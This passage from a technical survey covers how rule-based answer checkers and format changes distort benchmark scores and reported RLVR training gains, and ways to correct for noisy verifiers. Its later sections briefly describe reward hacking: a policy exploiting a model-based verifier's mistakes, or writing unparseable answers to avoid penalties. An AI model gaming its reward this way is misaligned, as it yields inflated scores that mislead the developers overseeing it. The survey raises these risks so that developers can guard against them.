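The first three rows provide little evidence about answer-matching checkers, because the conventional method there compared the probabilities of the options and did not check a written answer. Gemma-2's lowest score, 25%, is the score expected from random guessing among four options.

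NarrativeQA and MATH are better evidence. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the conventional score counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets only half credit when the reference answer is "50 years". On MATH, a program extracted the answer and compared it symbolically, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's. Hua and colleagues conclude that a well-designed rule-based method can be stable. But their MATH templates were an easy test, since they mostly changed the worked examples and headings such as "Problem" and "Answer". A stable checker can also be wrong if it rejects the same correct answers under every template.

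Some of the sensitivity to wording is real. For each benchmark, three people labelled one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The model was always right or always wrong on 73% of the questions overall and 68% of those from MATH. On the rest, the wording changed whether the answer was correct, though these changes largely cancel out in an average score.

Random variation can also look like an effect of format. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and found that scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The variation was largest on small tests such as AIME 2024, where one question is worth 3.3 points.

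Hochlehnert and colleagues also compared two evaluation programs, lighteval and evalchemy, on AIME 2024 with three seeds. One model scored 26.6% with both, and the other scored 22.2% with lighteval and 17.7% with evalchemy. The second model's gap amounts to four answers out of 90, and the programs differ in their prompts, how they run the model and how they extract answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least 30 runs on small tests, and answer extraction that tolerates different formats so that a change in format isn't mistaken for an improvement. Grading stored responses twice, as Hasan and Lwowski did, avoids random variation between runs.

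### Mathematics with a language model as grader

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared rule-based scoring of 36 models on 15 tests with a language model's labels. The prompt asked models to end with the line "Final answer: [answer]". A search pattern extracted the answer, and the rules then required an exact match for multiple-choice questions and used Math-Verify for mathematics. The language model's labels agreed with human judgements 97.5% of the time on a sample of 3,212 annotations.

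The table shows how many points some models gained or lost when rules replaced the labels, and how far they moved in the ranking of all 36.

| Model and type of test | Total change | From extraction | From comparison | Places gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 | −13 |
| Llama-3 8B, mathematics | −5.4 | −0.8 | −4.6 | +4 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | −18 |
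| Qwen-3 4B, multiple choice | −3.2 | −0.5 | −2.7 | +4 |
| Gemma-3 4B, multiple choice | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 | +6 |

Larger models tended to make fewer format errors, but these rows show that the tendency is unreliable. Gemma-3 4B rose six places in the ranking with almost no change in its score, because the rules lowered other models' scores more. Qwen-3 32B nearly always wrote its answer where the prompt asked for it, but still lost 23 points when the program compared that answer with the reference. It may have included the option's text as well as its letter.

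A better comparison program doesn't help if the answer can't be extracted first. More than 60% of Llama-3 70B's mathematics responses had no readable answer, but the model lost only 29 points at the extraction stage, so over half of those responses were wrong anyway.

On MATH, the rules matched the labels on 73.3% of responses, compared with 93.7% for a small judge that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained. On AIME 2025, the figures were 91.6% and 92.5%. These are less informative because the models got most of the questions wrong, so a grader that rejected everything would have matched about 85% of the labels.

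Other evaluators are also moving away from rule-based checking. *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation* (Yosef, Anschel and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a language model to judge mathematics answers and describes failures of the rule-based checkers in the lighteval and SimpleRL frameworks. MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics problems, long relied on a SymPy parser. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the platform asked a model to restate its answer if the parser found a formatting error. A language model also graded every answer, and people reviewed the cases where it disagreed with the parser, which made up fewer than 1% of answers. Despite this low rate of disagreement, MathArena replaced the parser with one based on a language model in August 2026.

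A language model judge that only reads an output can be too generous when correctness depends on what the output does. *DataClawEval* (2026), a benchmark for data engineering, uses scripts to run each output against a live database and check the results row by row. Two language models that graded the same outputs from their text alone gave most of them higher scores than the scripts did, so the benchmark kept its rule-based grading.

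### Whether following the format should count

Before Hugging Face changed the leaderboard's checker, its staff defended the strict rule. In a September 2024 forum thread, *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, SandInTheDunes pointed out the model's suspiciously low mathematics score. The leaderboard team replied that the model often gave good answers but ignored the format of the examples, and that the penalty was deliberate because a good model should be able to follow examples. SandInTheDunes objected that users care whether the answer is right. The team answered that users also need models to copy a format, for instance when writing data, and that the penalty exposed models that had become too tied to one format.

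A program that reads a model's output may fail if the answer is in the wrong place, however good the mathematics is. A model that boxes every answer, even after seeing five examples that don't, could be difficult to use with such a program.

Testing whether models follow a format was a poor justification for this score, because the leaderboard presented it as a measure of mathematical ability and already had a separate test, IFEval, for following instructions. A model that ignored formats could therefore lose points twice in the overall ranking. The checker also rejected intervals and matrices from models that had copied the examples' closing sentence perfectly, so those rejections weren't caused by a failure to follow the examples. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues agree that keeping to a format is an important skill, but argue that it shouldn't distort measurements of other skills.

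A strict score is appropriate when software will read the answers and the prompt states the format it needs. The checker should then reject a correct answer only if it breaks that format. A lenient score is appropriate for claims about knowledge or mathematical ability, including the claim that a trained model is better at mathematics than its base model. Lenient grading should accept any clear statement of the correct answer, but it should not supply an answer the model never gave, which MMAD's checker did.

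Strict matching can change how models rank as well as lower their scores. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), exact matching rejected 48 of 115 correct answers to open-ended questions and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. This would give an accuracy of 48% when the true figure was 82%. If one model loses 34 points this way and another loses none, the worse model can easily score higher.

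Hasan and Lwowski recommend that benchmarks publish scores under at least two scoring rules, along with the share of responses that break the format. This takes little extra work, because the same stored responses can be scored under each rule. The choice of rule doesn't matter for a model whose scores agree, but if they differ, someone should read a sample of the disputed responses. The higher score may depend partly on guesswork in the checking, and the lower one may leave out correct answers.

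## How much of a reported training gain is a change of format

Developers usually report the effect of reinforcement learning as a gain, the trained model's score minus the score of the base model it started from. If a checker rejected the same share of correct answers from both models, the gain would shrink by that share. But training teaches the model to put its answers where the checker searches for them, so the checker often misses more of the base model's correct answers than of the trained model's. The reported gain then includes questions that the base model already answered correctly.

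*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured this part of the gain, the format gain, on models that other developers had trained and released.

### Scoring the same outputs twice

Lyu's method needs no new training. The base model and its trained successor answer the same questions, and two answer extractors score the stored outputs. One is copied from public evaluation or training code. The other is Lyu's own, which accepts an option letter in a box, after a phrase such as "the answer is", or alone on a line. Lyu's extractor applies the same rules to both models and counts a response as wrong if it finds no stated answer. The format gain is the gain under the public extractor minus the gain under Lyu's.

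One question from the ARC-Challenge science test asks for a runner's average speed. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, ends its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The version that the SimpleRL-Zoo project trained on mathematics ends with `\boxed{B}`. An extractor that reads only boxed answers marks the first response wrong and the second right. Over 500 questions, this extractor shows a gain of 30.6 points in accuracy from training. Lyu's extractor shows a gain of 9.8 points on the same outputs, so the change of format accounts for the other 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain.

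The true gain in correct answers was probably even smaller. Lyu's extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's 500 responses, compared with 7 of the trained model's. In 43 of those 56, the base model had chosen the correct option but written it in a form the extractor doesn't recognise, such as the whole option on its own line. An extractor from the Qwen developers' evaluation code can read these answers, and the gain measured with it is 1.0 point.

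### Multiple-choice questions outside mathematics

Developers often cite higher scores on general multiple-choice tests as evidence that training on mathematics improves reasoning more widely. Lyu's main result covers four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on three such tests, ARC-Challenge, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. Across 46 pooled comparisons, each combining one pair of models, one benchmark, one prompt and one public extractor, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with Lyu's. By this measure, 82% of the reported gain was format gain, with a 95% interval of 77% to 87%.

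Among responses with a readable answer, 58% of the trained models' contained a box, compared with 27% of the base models'. Asking for a box in the prompt narrowed the difference but didn't remove it, because the base models still boxed fewer than half of their answers. The format gain was 79% of the reported gain with that request and 86% without it.

This result could be an artifact of Lyu's extractor, so Lyu also had two language models identify the answers in 2,720 of the responses, with a third to settle disagreements. They were not told which model had written a response or which option was correct. By their readings, 77% of the gain came from format. When the extractor found an answer, theirs matched it 98.6% of the time. They also found answers the extractor had missed, and these were more often correct for the trained models, which explains the lower estimate. Its interval runs from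 70% to 85%, so the two estimates may not differ. No person has checked the language models' readings.

Lyu pooled only comparisons in which the public extractor reported a clear gain, which favours cases where a change of format inflated the score. Including all 100 comparisons that Lyu's extractor could read cuts the average reported gain from 22.5 to 7.5 points and the average gain in answers from 4.0 to 1.6, but lowers the format share only to 79%. The share is therefore more reliable than the size of either gain.

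The choice of public extractor matters more. Two of the four read only boxed answers and account for 89% of the pooled gain, with format shares of 85% and 83%. The Qwen developers' extractor also searches the text for option letters, and its format share is 56%. It showed a clear gain in only 9 of its 25 readable comparisons, so in most cases there was little gain to divide.

The remaining extractor looks for a line of the form "Answer: B", which neither prompt requested. It scored the trained models at exactly 0% in 14 of 25 comparisons because they had put their answers in boxes, so a change of format can also appear as a loss.

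### Where the format gain nearly disappears

On the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH-500, extractors that read boxed answers measure an average gain of 9.7 points, and Lyu's measures 9.6. Both the base and the trained models already box almost all of their answers to such questions, so training had little room to improve the format. Extractors that take the last number understate the gain. One from the verl library measures an average of 7.3 points, compared with 9.9 for Lyu's.

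Lyu also tested Qwen2.5-32B and a successor trained with DAPO, a different recipe. Only 2.1% of the reported multiple-choice gain was format gain, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. Lyu had decided in advance that a share below 40% on this pair would limit the main finding to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer.

This result is weaker evidence against format gains than it looks. When the prompt asked for a boxed answer, the 32B base model boxed 99% of its answers, and the public extractors measured a gain of 6.4 points, close to the 5.8 from Lyu's extractor. But seven of the nine comparisons used the prompt without that request, and there the base model boxed about 1% of its answers and the trained model 15%. An extractor that reads only boxes measured gains of 10 to 12 points from those few boxed answers. Lyu's extractor measured gains of about the same size from the full set of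 answers, so, as Lyu notes, the two gains do not come from the same answers.

The format share also depends on what counts as format. In a pilot with a different system prompt, the share was 31% for a pair and benchmark where the main study found 88% and 86%. Under the pilot's prompt, the base model gave no readable answer in 45% of its responses, compared with 24% for the trained model. Lyu's extractor counts a missing answer as wrong, so learning to state an answer counts as a gain in answers rather than in format. When the extractor found an answer, the base model was right 55.8% of the time and the trained model 56.7%.

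None of these percentages applies directly to a published score, because Lyu used different prompts and didn't reproduce any developer's evaluation. SimpleRL-Zoo reports that training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 38.0% to 56.6% on MMLU. With a prompt that asks for a boxed answer, Lyu's extractor gives 53.6% before training and 57.4% after. The trained scores nearly match, but the base scores are almost 16 points apart. The original evaluation may have missed many of the base model's answers. It also sampled words more randomly than Lyu did, which may have lowered the base model's score more than the trained model's.

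Lyu looked at 18 recent releases and found 17 sets of published multiple-choice results from outside the training domain. At least 13 of these were scored by extracting answers from generated text, so a change of format could have affected the scores, but Lyu's survey doesn't show by how much.

### Strict and lenient scores in mathematics

Format gains can be large in mathematics too if the base model doesn't already use the required format. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, trained models to write the final answer after `####`, the convention in the GSM8K dataset. Their strict score counts only a number after `####`, while their lenient score uses the last number in the response if no number follows `####`. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, made a similar comparison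 with a reward that required a box or answer tags.

The table gives the gains in points and the share of each strict gain that survives lenient scoring.

| Study | Model and test | Strict gain | Lenient gain | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 64.3 | 4.6 | 7% |
| Chang and colleagues | The same, reworded prompt | 20.1 | 3.9 | 19% |
| Chang and colleagues | SmolLM2-1.7B, GSM8K | 31.3 | 5.2 | 16% |
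| Chang and colleagues | OLMo-2 7B, GSM8K, mean of three runs | 19.9 | 4.2 | 21% |
| Chang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 13.9 | −0.2 | None |
| Du and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on GSM8K, GSM8K | 23 | 5 | 22% |
| Du and colleagues | The same, MATH-500 | 13 | 3 | 23% |

The lenient gain varies much less than the share. Rewording the prompt raised the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B's strict score from 11.1% to 54.4% and cut its strict gain from training by more than two thirds, but changed its lenient gain by less than a point. The share mostly reflects how often the starting model missed the required format, so the lenient gain in points is better for comparing studies.

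Chang and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the required format. When they asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to put its answer in a box instead of after hash signs, and rewarded that format, its strict gain fell from 69.1 to 6.9 points. SmolLM2, which used neither format reliably at the start, gained about 30 points with each. In three runs that trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH problems with boxed answers required, the strict and lenient gains differed by at most 0.4 points.

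In these mathematics experiments, almost all of the gain remains if the starting model already writes the required format, and less than a quarter remains if it doesn't. Lyu's multiple-choice results fit this pattern, with 18% of the gain remaining for the 7B models.

Lenient scoring can also make mistakes, because the last number in a response isn't always the model's answer. Chang and colleagues therefore had two people judge 625 responses. These judgements put the gain at 2 to 5 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 2 to 10 for SmolLM2, in line with the lenient scores. But the sample was small, and the 95% interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B runs from a loss of 27 points to a gain of 30. The human labels show that strict scoring exaggerated this model's gain by at least 34 points, but not that its answers improved.

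### Format changes early in training

A policy seems to learn the format before anything else. Lyu reports that developers at the Chinese company Xiaomi noticed this with *MiMo* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model whose first training steps mainly adapted it to the program that extracts answers. They used no format reward, only Math-Verify's check of mathematics answers and test results for code.

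*MiMo*'s scores are consistent with this observation. Training raised the base model from 37.4% to 93.6% on MATH-500, but only from 32.9% to 56.4% on AIME 2024, a much harder test. The starting score on MATH-500 looks too low for a model that could solve a third of the AIME problems. In the same report, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the AIME problems but 74.6% of MATH-500. Much of the 56-point rise on MATH-500 may therefore come from correct answers that the evaluation failed to extract before training, although different settings for the two tests could also explain the mismatch.

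Du and colleagues looked for the change inside a model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. They trained a single autoencoder on activity from the base model and all its training checkpoints, so they could follow the same features over 600 steps. Researchers normally train a separate autoencoder for each model, but the resulting features don't correspond between models.

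Only about ten features changed substantially, and the largest changes were in the last layers. Training strengthened features that respond to arithmetic operators, line and paragraph breaks, and the edges of LaTeX formulas, and weakened features that respond to the things and units a problem is about. About 86% of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 steps.

To test whether these features cause the change in scores, Du and colleagues strengthened them artificially in the untrained model.

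| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Responses in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Untrained, features strengthened | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Trained | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Strengthening the features reproduced the whole gain under strict scoring, whereas the paper's abstract reports 80%. The test makes the method look better than it is, because the table shows only the best of four strengths, and the highest strength reduced strict accuracy to zero. Judging from the scores and their intervals, the test had about 120 problems, so the differences under lenient scoring amount to only a few answers.

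Longer training improved more than the format. After another 2,000 steps, strict accuracy was 40.8%, up from 5.0% in the untrained model, and lenient accuracy was also 40.8%, up from 30.0%. The lenient gain is about 30% of the strict gain, a larger share than in the short runs, but on a test of this size it amounts to only about 13 answers.

Some of the gain that isn't due to format comes from greater consistency. Du and colleagues found 29 GSM8K problems that a different model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model could already solve each of them at least once in 64 attempts, and about 24% of its single attempts were correct.

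### Base models with scores that are too low

A base model can score too low for reasons other than where it writes its answers. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. In most of them, the reported base score was well below the score in the model's official release or in a standardised evaluation. In several cases, the trained model did worse than the correctly measured base model. They attribute the low base scores to answer formats and parsing, unsuitable sampling settings, different length limits and the lack of worked examples in the prompt.

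The essay's first case is *Spurious Rewards*, in which Shao and colleagues started from a score of 49.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3% for the same model. Measured from 64.3%, the gain from correct rewards falls from 29.1 points to 14.2, and the gain from random rewards from 21.4 to 6.5. The gain from rewarding any boxed answer disappears, because that run ended below the higher starting point, at about 63%.

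Another case is the experiment that trained on a single question and reported a gain of 37.6 points on MATH-500. According to a summary of the essay by Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, the objections were that the sampling temperature was unsuitable and that the two models were evaluated with different procedures. The gain is only 14.6 points when measured from the untrained model's score with a worked example in the prompt.

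These subtractions assume that a better evaluation would raise only the base score. If it also raised the trained score, they remove too much of the reported gain. Chandak and colleagues compared scores from different evaluations, so they could not test this. Scoring both models' outputs with the same program, as Lyu did, avoids the problem.

The Spurious Rewards team came closest to replying in a later post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, which doesn't name the essay. They accept that base scores vary with the prompt and report that their original findings hold across several prompts. Shao and colleagues report the same gains as before in the ICML 2026 conference version of the paper.

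The post also reports that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points without training. This result supports the essay's complaint at least as much as it answers it, because training with random rewards gained only 2 points more. Format also isn't the only reason for low base scores, since adding the sentence "Let's solve this using Python" raised the same model's score by 15.0 points, about as much as the disputed difference between the two baselines.

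Worked examples in the prompt are an easy way to teach a base model the expected format. Du and colleagues compared a base model and a trained model with and without such examples.

| Model and prompt | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base, no examples | 39.6% | 36.0% |
| Base, with examples | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| Trained, no examples | 76.0% | 61.4% |
| Trained, with examples | 73.2% | 45.0% |

On GSM8K, including examples in the prompt raised the base model's score nearly as much as training did. On MATH-500, the examples raised it about a third as much. When each model gets its best prompt, the trained model still scores 16 points higher on MATH-500. When both models get the examples, training appears to add nothing, but only because the examples lowered the trained model's score.

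### Letting every model practise first

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, had every model practise on the benchmark before testing it. They first trained each model by reinforcement learning on one question with a known answer, to teach it the format. They then trained it on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding each response that agreed with the majority of the model's 32 attempts.

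Before practice, published scores for models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were on average 27.07 points above the base model's. After practice, the difference almost vanished. For a Llama-based pair, the difference on MATH-500 fell from 49.4 to 5.75 points. The base model's score rose from 0.6% to 40.5%, while the trained version's went from 50.0% to 46.3%. Models such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's solutions, kept their lead.

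Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. However, the base model's practice is itself reinforcement learning, so it could improve the model's mathematics as well as its format. If the original training taught a real skill, practice might teach the base model the same skill and close the gap between the two models. The remaining difference therefore does not measure how much the original training improved the answers.

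In a separate check, models trained on half of MATH-500 did almost equally well on the other half. Memorisation of particular questions is therefore unlikely to explain the gain, but the check doesn't separate format from skill. Lyu's method separates them more directly because it leaves the models unchanged.

### When a trained format overrides the user's request

A learned format can persist when a user asks for a different one. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to put GSM8K answers in a box, then asked it to write them after hash signs. Before this training, the model followed the request in 95% of its responses. Afterwards, the rate was 60%, 26%, 98%, 60% and 21% in five training runs that differed only in random seed. In the four runs that got worse, almost every response that did not follow the request used a box. Two other wordings of the request gave the same pattern.

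Neither a test that calls for boxed answers nor a lenient checker would reveal this problem. Models trained to use boxes and models trained to use hash signs scored almost the same on GSM8K when checked with Math-Verify, which can read both formats. But software that reads only the text after the hash signs would miss most of the answers from two of the five models.

This loss doesn't always occur. OLMo-2 models that already followed requests for the data formats JSON and XML more than 97% of the time showed almost no interference after training on one of the two formats.

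Training a model to use a particular format can also make its reported answer wrong. Chang and colleagues gave MATH-500 problems to a model that had learned on GSM8K to write its final answer after hash signs. In 67 of 500 responses, it put the correct answer in a box and then wrote an incorrect one after the hash signs. One response reached −50 and then reported 50. GSM8K answers are plain numbers, so the model had little practice writing anything more complicated after hash signs.

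Over three such training runs, the strict score on MATH-500 rose by an average of 8.5 points. But human judges estimated that the models' final answers had become 7 to 10 points less accurate, though the uncertainty range includes a gain of 6 points.

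## Ways to reduce wrongful rejection without a model as judge

A model-based verifier can accept correct answers that the rules reject, but it needs extra compute, and a policy may learn to exploit its mistakes. Developers can also make answers easier to check, write better rules, adjust the training update for the checker's expected errors, or stop comparing answers.

### Making answers easier to check

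The easiest step is to specify in the prompt where the policy should put its answer, for example in a box on the last line. Gupta and Joshi report that answer extraction alone can shift MATH scores by up to 10 points, and a fixed place for the answer removes much of that uncertainty. Notation can still vary unless the prompt specifies it too, and the checker must then be able to parse the requested notation, which the one in *Guided-RLVR* could not. Developers can catch such a mismatch before training by writing a few stored answers in the requested form and running the checker on them.

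Base models often ignore formatting instructions. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training runs on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) advises starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns the format by imitating worked examples. If the reward then stays at zero, Verma suggests first checking the answer extractor, the format reward and whether rewards vary within groups.

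Fine-tuning the policy to use the accepted form helps most on hard questions. Suppose one rollout in eight is correct and the policy uses the accepted form in 1% of its rollouts. About 1% of groups of eight rollouts will then contain a rewarded answer. If fine-tuning raises the use of that form to 30%, the share of groups with a rewarded answer rises to 26%, and if the policy always uses the form, it rises to 66%. Fine-tuning requires a set of worked examples and may create a habit that is hard to undo, since Chang and colleagues found that a trained format can override what a user asks for.

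Developers can also change the questions. For DAPO, the recipe behind the 32-billion-parameter model in Lyu's comparison, the developers had a language model rewrite questions so that every answer was an integer. If the original answer is (3 + √5)/2, the new question asks for a + b + c, where the original answer is written as (a + √b)/c. The stored answer becomes 10, which almost any checker can match.

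This creates some new errors. A policy that wrongly arrives at (2 + √6)/2 also reports 10 and earns the reward. If the question doesn't rule out unsimplified forms, a policy can also arrive at (6 + √20)/4, which equals the original answer, but report 30 and miss the reward. The policy also gets no practice in writing final answers that aren't integers. DAPO changed the training algorithm as well, so its benchmark results don't show how much the switch to integer answers contributed.

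### Leaving out questions that are hard to check

Dropping problems whose answers are hard to match takes even less work, and Xu and colleagues note that developers often do it. But removing every problem for which their audit found a wrongly rejected answer would shrink the dataset by up to 16%.

The TinyV paper also tests what a policy misses if it trains only on easily checked questions. It compares policies trained on 5,000 random DeepScaleR questions, whose answers are mostly plain numbers or simple expressions, with those from its TinyV experiment, which were trained on 5,000 hard-to-check questions. HardVerify-Math tests policies on hard-to-check questions, and the "other tests" columns show average scores across MATH-500, AMC and OlympiadBench.

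| Training questions and reward | Qwen2.5-7B, HardVerify-Math | Qwen2.5-7B, other tests | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HardVerify-Math | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check, rules | 53.0% | 47.9% | 55.8% | 56.9% |
| Hard to check, rules | 58.6% | 49.5% | 62.7% | 55.3% |
| Hard to check, rules and TinyV | 68.7% | 49.7% | 69.1% | 56.9% |

On HardVerify-Math, the policies trained on easily checked questions scored lowest, 6 to 7 points behind policies trained with a rule-based checker that wrongly rejected many of their answers. On the other tests, neither set of training questions gave consistently better results. Xu and colleagues conclude that training on simple, clean answers leaves a model unprepared for complicated ones.

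The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how easily answers can be checked. Half of HardVerify-Math comes from Big-Math, which also supplied the hard-to-check training questions, though the team kept the two sets from overlapping. The team also chose those training questions for their difficulty, but drew the DeepScaleR ones at random. In the rules-only runs in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, however, training on easily checked questions gave the higher score on hard-to-check tests, by about 3 points. Dropping hard-to-check questions may therefore do little harm in some datasets, but developers can't assume so without testing on such questions.

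### Rules that can abstain

Better matching rules let developers keep questions whose correct answers can be written in different ways. Some fixes are simple, like deleting a final full stop, but others depend on the question. Treating 1 + 3.14 as equal to 1 + π is wrong if a question asks for an exact value, but reasonable in an applied problem that expects a rounded one. A rule that must either accept or reject this match for every question will be wrong in one of these cases.

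*AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) avoids this by letting each rule return "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain". The method runs the current verifier on 5,000 labelled examples and groups its recurring errors. For each group, it drafts a card that specifies when a rule applies, how the rule compares answers and when it should abstain, with examples and counterexamples. If ordinary code can make the comparison, the card becomes a small program.

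A new program has to pass four checks before it joins the library:

- It gives the right verdict on the examples that prompted it.
- It abstains or gives the right verdict on similar-looking counterexamples.
- It covers cases that no existing rule covers.
- It adds no errors when the whole library runs on all 5,000 examples again.

These checks keep the rules narrow, but they don't guarantee that a rule is accurate. If a rule applied to only 60 of the 5,000 examples and got all of them right, its true error rate could still be as high as 5%.

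When every rule abstains, a language model decides. The table gives accuracy averaged over four collections of labelled answers.

| Verifier | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 57.38% |
| Math-Verify | 65.80% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini with the collections' own prompts | 91.03% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini with AutoVerifier's prompt | 91.29% |
| AutoVerifier's rules, then GPT-5.4-Mini | 93.05% |

Most of the 27-point lead over Math-Verify comes from the language model. The rules add 1.76 points and reduce calls to the model by 32.13%, so the model still judges about two thirds of the answers. If the rules handled a similar share of each collection, they were about 5 points more accurate than the model on the answers they decided, which is good evidence for using code in those cases. However, these results are from stored answers and may not carry over to training. xVerify's large lead over Math-Verify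 on stored answers led to a gain of less than a point in training.

A language model can also write the checking rules instead of judging answers. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) shows a model the current Python checker with its false positives and false negatives, and prompts it to identify the loopholes and excessive restrictions that caused them. A second prompt is used to generate improved versions, preferably ones that replace weak checks rather than add more. The finished program runs without a model. The approach depends on how well the model writes checks. For software repair, Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected the reference solution.

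Letting the checker abstain could help in training even with no model to fall back on, if the algorithm leaves the undecided rollouts out of the group. In the earlier group of eight, the checker accepts three correct answers and can't read three other correct ones, and the remaining two are wrong. If the unread answers count as wrong, each gets an advantage of −0.77. If they are left out, they get 0, while each accepted answer gets +0.82 and each wrong one −1.22.

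The drawback is that the policy is then penalised less for an unreadable answer than for a wrong one, so it could learn to write answers no rule can parse when it is uncertain. Developers would have to monitor how often the rules abstain, and perhaps apply a small penalty when they do.

### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If developers know how often a checker errs, they can adjust the rewards without changing the checker. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives two such adjustments, a backward correction and a forward correction.

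The backward correction replaces the rewards of 1 and 0 with two other numbers, a for an accepted answer and b for a rejected one. It chooses them so that correct answers earn 1 on average and wrong answers earn 0. With FN and FP as the two error rates, this requires

(1 − FN) × a + FN × b = 1

FP × a + (1 − FP) × b = 0

The solution is

a = (1 − FP) / J  and  b = −FP / J

where J is again 1 − FN − FP. If the checker rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, J is 0.75, so an accepted answer earns 1.27 and a rejected one −0.07. A correct answer then earns 0.8 × 1.27 − 0.2 × 0.07 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.05 × 1.27 − 0.95 × 0.07 = 0, apart from rounding.

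The idea is older than RLVR. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) extends it to rewards with more than two levels by inverting a table of error probabilities, and *CleanRM* (2026) solves the same kind of equations for the loss that trains a reward model.

In GRPO, applying the backward correction before the rewards are normalised leaves the advantages unchanged. The correction subtracts FP from every reward and divides the result by J, but GRPO then undoes both operations by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Gupta and Joshi note that Cai and colleagues, like El Mansouri and colleagues, therefore apply their corrections after normalisation.

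### Why the forward correction needs only one rate

The forward correction doesn't try to recover the true reward. It weights each response's contribution to the update so that the average update points in the right direction, whatever its size. A weight of FN for accepted answers and −(1 − FN) for rejected ones does this. A correct answer gets an average weight of

(1 − FN) × FN − FN × (1 − FN) = 0

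and a wrong one gets

FP × FN − (1 − FP) × (1 − FN) = −J

The false-positive rate (FP) no longer appears in the first line and affects only the size of the second. Wrong answers become less likely relative to correct ones as long as J is positive, so there is no need to know FP. The table compares the schemes for the checker with 20% false negatives and 5% false positives.

| Scheme | Accepted | Rejected | Average, correct answer | Average, wrong answer | Gap |
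|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Backward | 1.27 | −0.07 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Forward | 0.20 | −0.80 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.75 |

Cai and colleagues report that the forward version converges faster and stays stable under heavier noise. This is probably because its weights always stay between −1 and 1. With 50% false negatives and 40% false positives, J is 0.1, and the backward correction gives a reward of 6 for an accepted answer and −4 for a rejected one, so a single verdict causes large swings in the update. The forward weights at the same error rates are +0.5 and −0.5.

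The last column of the table also shows that neither correction can do much against purely random errors, because only the gap affects the average update, and it favours correct answers in all three rows, even without a correction. The backward correction makes the gap larger, which matters if the training run also penalises drift from the starting model. It can also rebalance questions with different error rates, as in El Mansouri and colleagues' version of the theory, but only if developers know the rates for each question.

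### Results, and how to estimate the rate

The forward correction produced the rise from 20.4 to 31.2 that Cai and colleagues achieved with planted format errors. With real checkers, they gained 1.2 to 2.8 points, about as much as other experiments gained by adding a model-based verifier. Gupta and Joshi also report that training with uncorrected noise lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a school science test outside the training task, from 73.9 to 43.9.

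El Mansouri and colleagues raised scores by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in coding. Their rewards came from learned reward models, which had more errors to correct than rules do. One of these models, AceMath-7B-RM, rejected 39.2% of correct responses in their calibration data, about four times the usual rate for rules on mathematics questions.

A checker's error rates can be estimated before training, from labelled examples. Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training, using a small language model to recheck about 10% of rejections. Suppose the checker accepts 600 of 1,000 answers and rejects 400. The small model rechecks 40 of the rejected answers and finds that 10 are correct, which implies about 100 correct answers among all 400 rejections. If all 600 accepted answers are also correct, the false-negative rate is 100/700, or 14%. Because a sample of 40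 is small, the true rate could plausibly be between 7% and 20%, so the estimate should be averaged over several steps.

This method still uses a model, but gives it much less influence than a hybrid verifier does. If a policy produces a non-answer that the small model accepts, the non-answer earns no reward, but the estimated rate rises and the penalty for all rejected responses shrinks a little.

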